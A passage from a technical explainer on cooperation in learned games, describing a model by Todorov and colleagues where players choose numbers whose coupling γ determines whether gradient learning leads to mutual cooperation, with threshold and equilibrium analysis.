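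Conditional cooperation and unexploitability can therefore both still hold on average, and a player who meets random counterparts can use these averages to estimate its expected payoff, but neither property is guaranteed against a counterpart who picks the worst case.

### Players that are numbers

Todorov and colleagues study a game that needs neither proofs nor simulation. Each player chooses a number θ between −5 and 5. Player 1 cooperates with probability

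σ(θ₁ + γθ₂),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the same formula with the numbers swapped applies to player 2. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's number, and the rules of the game fix it in advance.

Both players start near zero and repeatedly adjust their own number in the direction that raises their own payoff. With Critch's payoffs, a small increase in θ₁ makes player 1 slightly more likely to cooperate, which costs 1 per unit of probability. It also makes player 2 more likely to cooperate, by γ times as much, and this is worth 2 per unit. The increase pays if 2γ > 1, so the players move towards cooperation when γ is above ½ and towards defection when it is below. For general payoffs, the threshold is

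γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for exploiting a cooperator and S for being the victim. Todorov and colleagues use 3, 1, 5 and 0, which gives 3/7, and their simulations closely match the formula.

Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. Suppose γ = 0.7 and both players have reached 5, where they almost always cooperate. With Critch's payoffs, a player who switches to −5 cooperates only 18% of the time while the counterpart still cooperates 82%, so switching raises the player's payoff from 2 to 2.45. Todorov and colleagues found a similar problem with their payoffs at γ = 0.7, but at γ = 1.5 mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

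That equilibrium depends on players having no number that lets them defect reliably, whereas in an ordinary program game anyone can submit DefectBot. At γ = 1.5, a player who switches to −5 against a counterpart at 5 still cooperates 92% of the time, because the counterpart's number outweighs the player's own. For the result to apply to real players, someone would have to enforce the formula.

The model also assumes that each player's behaviour can respond to the exact value of the other's parameter. Real players might see only part of each other's parameters, or see them with errors. Todorov and colleagues leave these cases to future work.

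They do extend the model by adding the output h of a neural network with four hidden units. The formula becomes σ(αθ₁ + βθ₂ + h), where β/α plays the role of γ. In some runs, training adjusted α, β and the network's weights as well as the players' numbers. The players learned to cooperate if they started with α = 1 and β = 1.5, which puts β/α above the threshold. If α and β both started at zero, so that θ₁ and θ₂ had little effect on behaviour at first, training did not reliably lead to cooperation.
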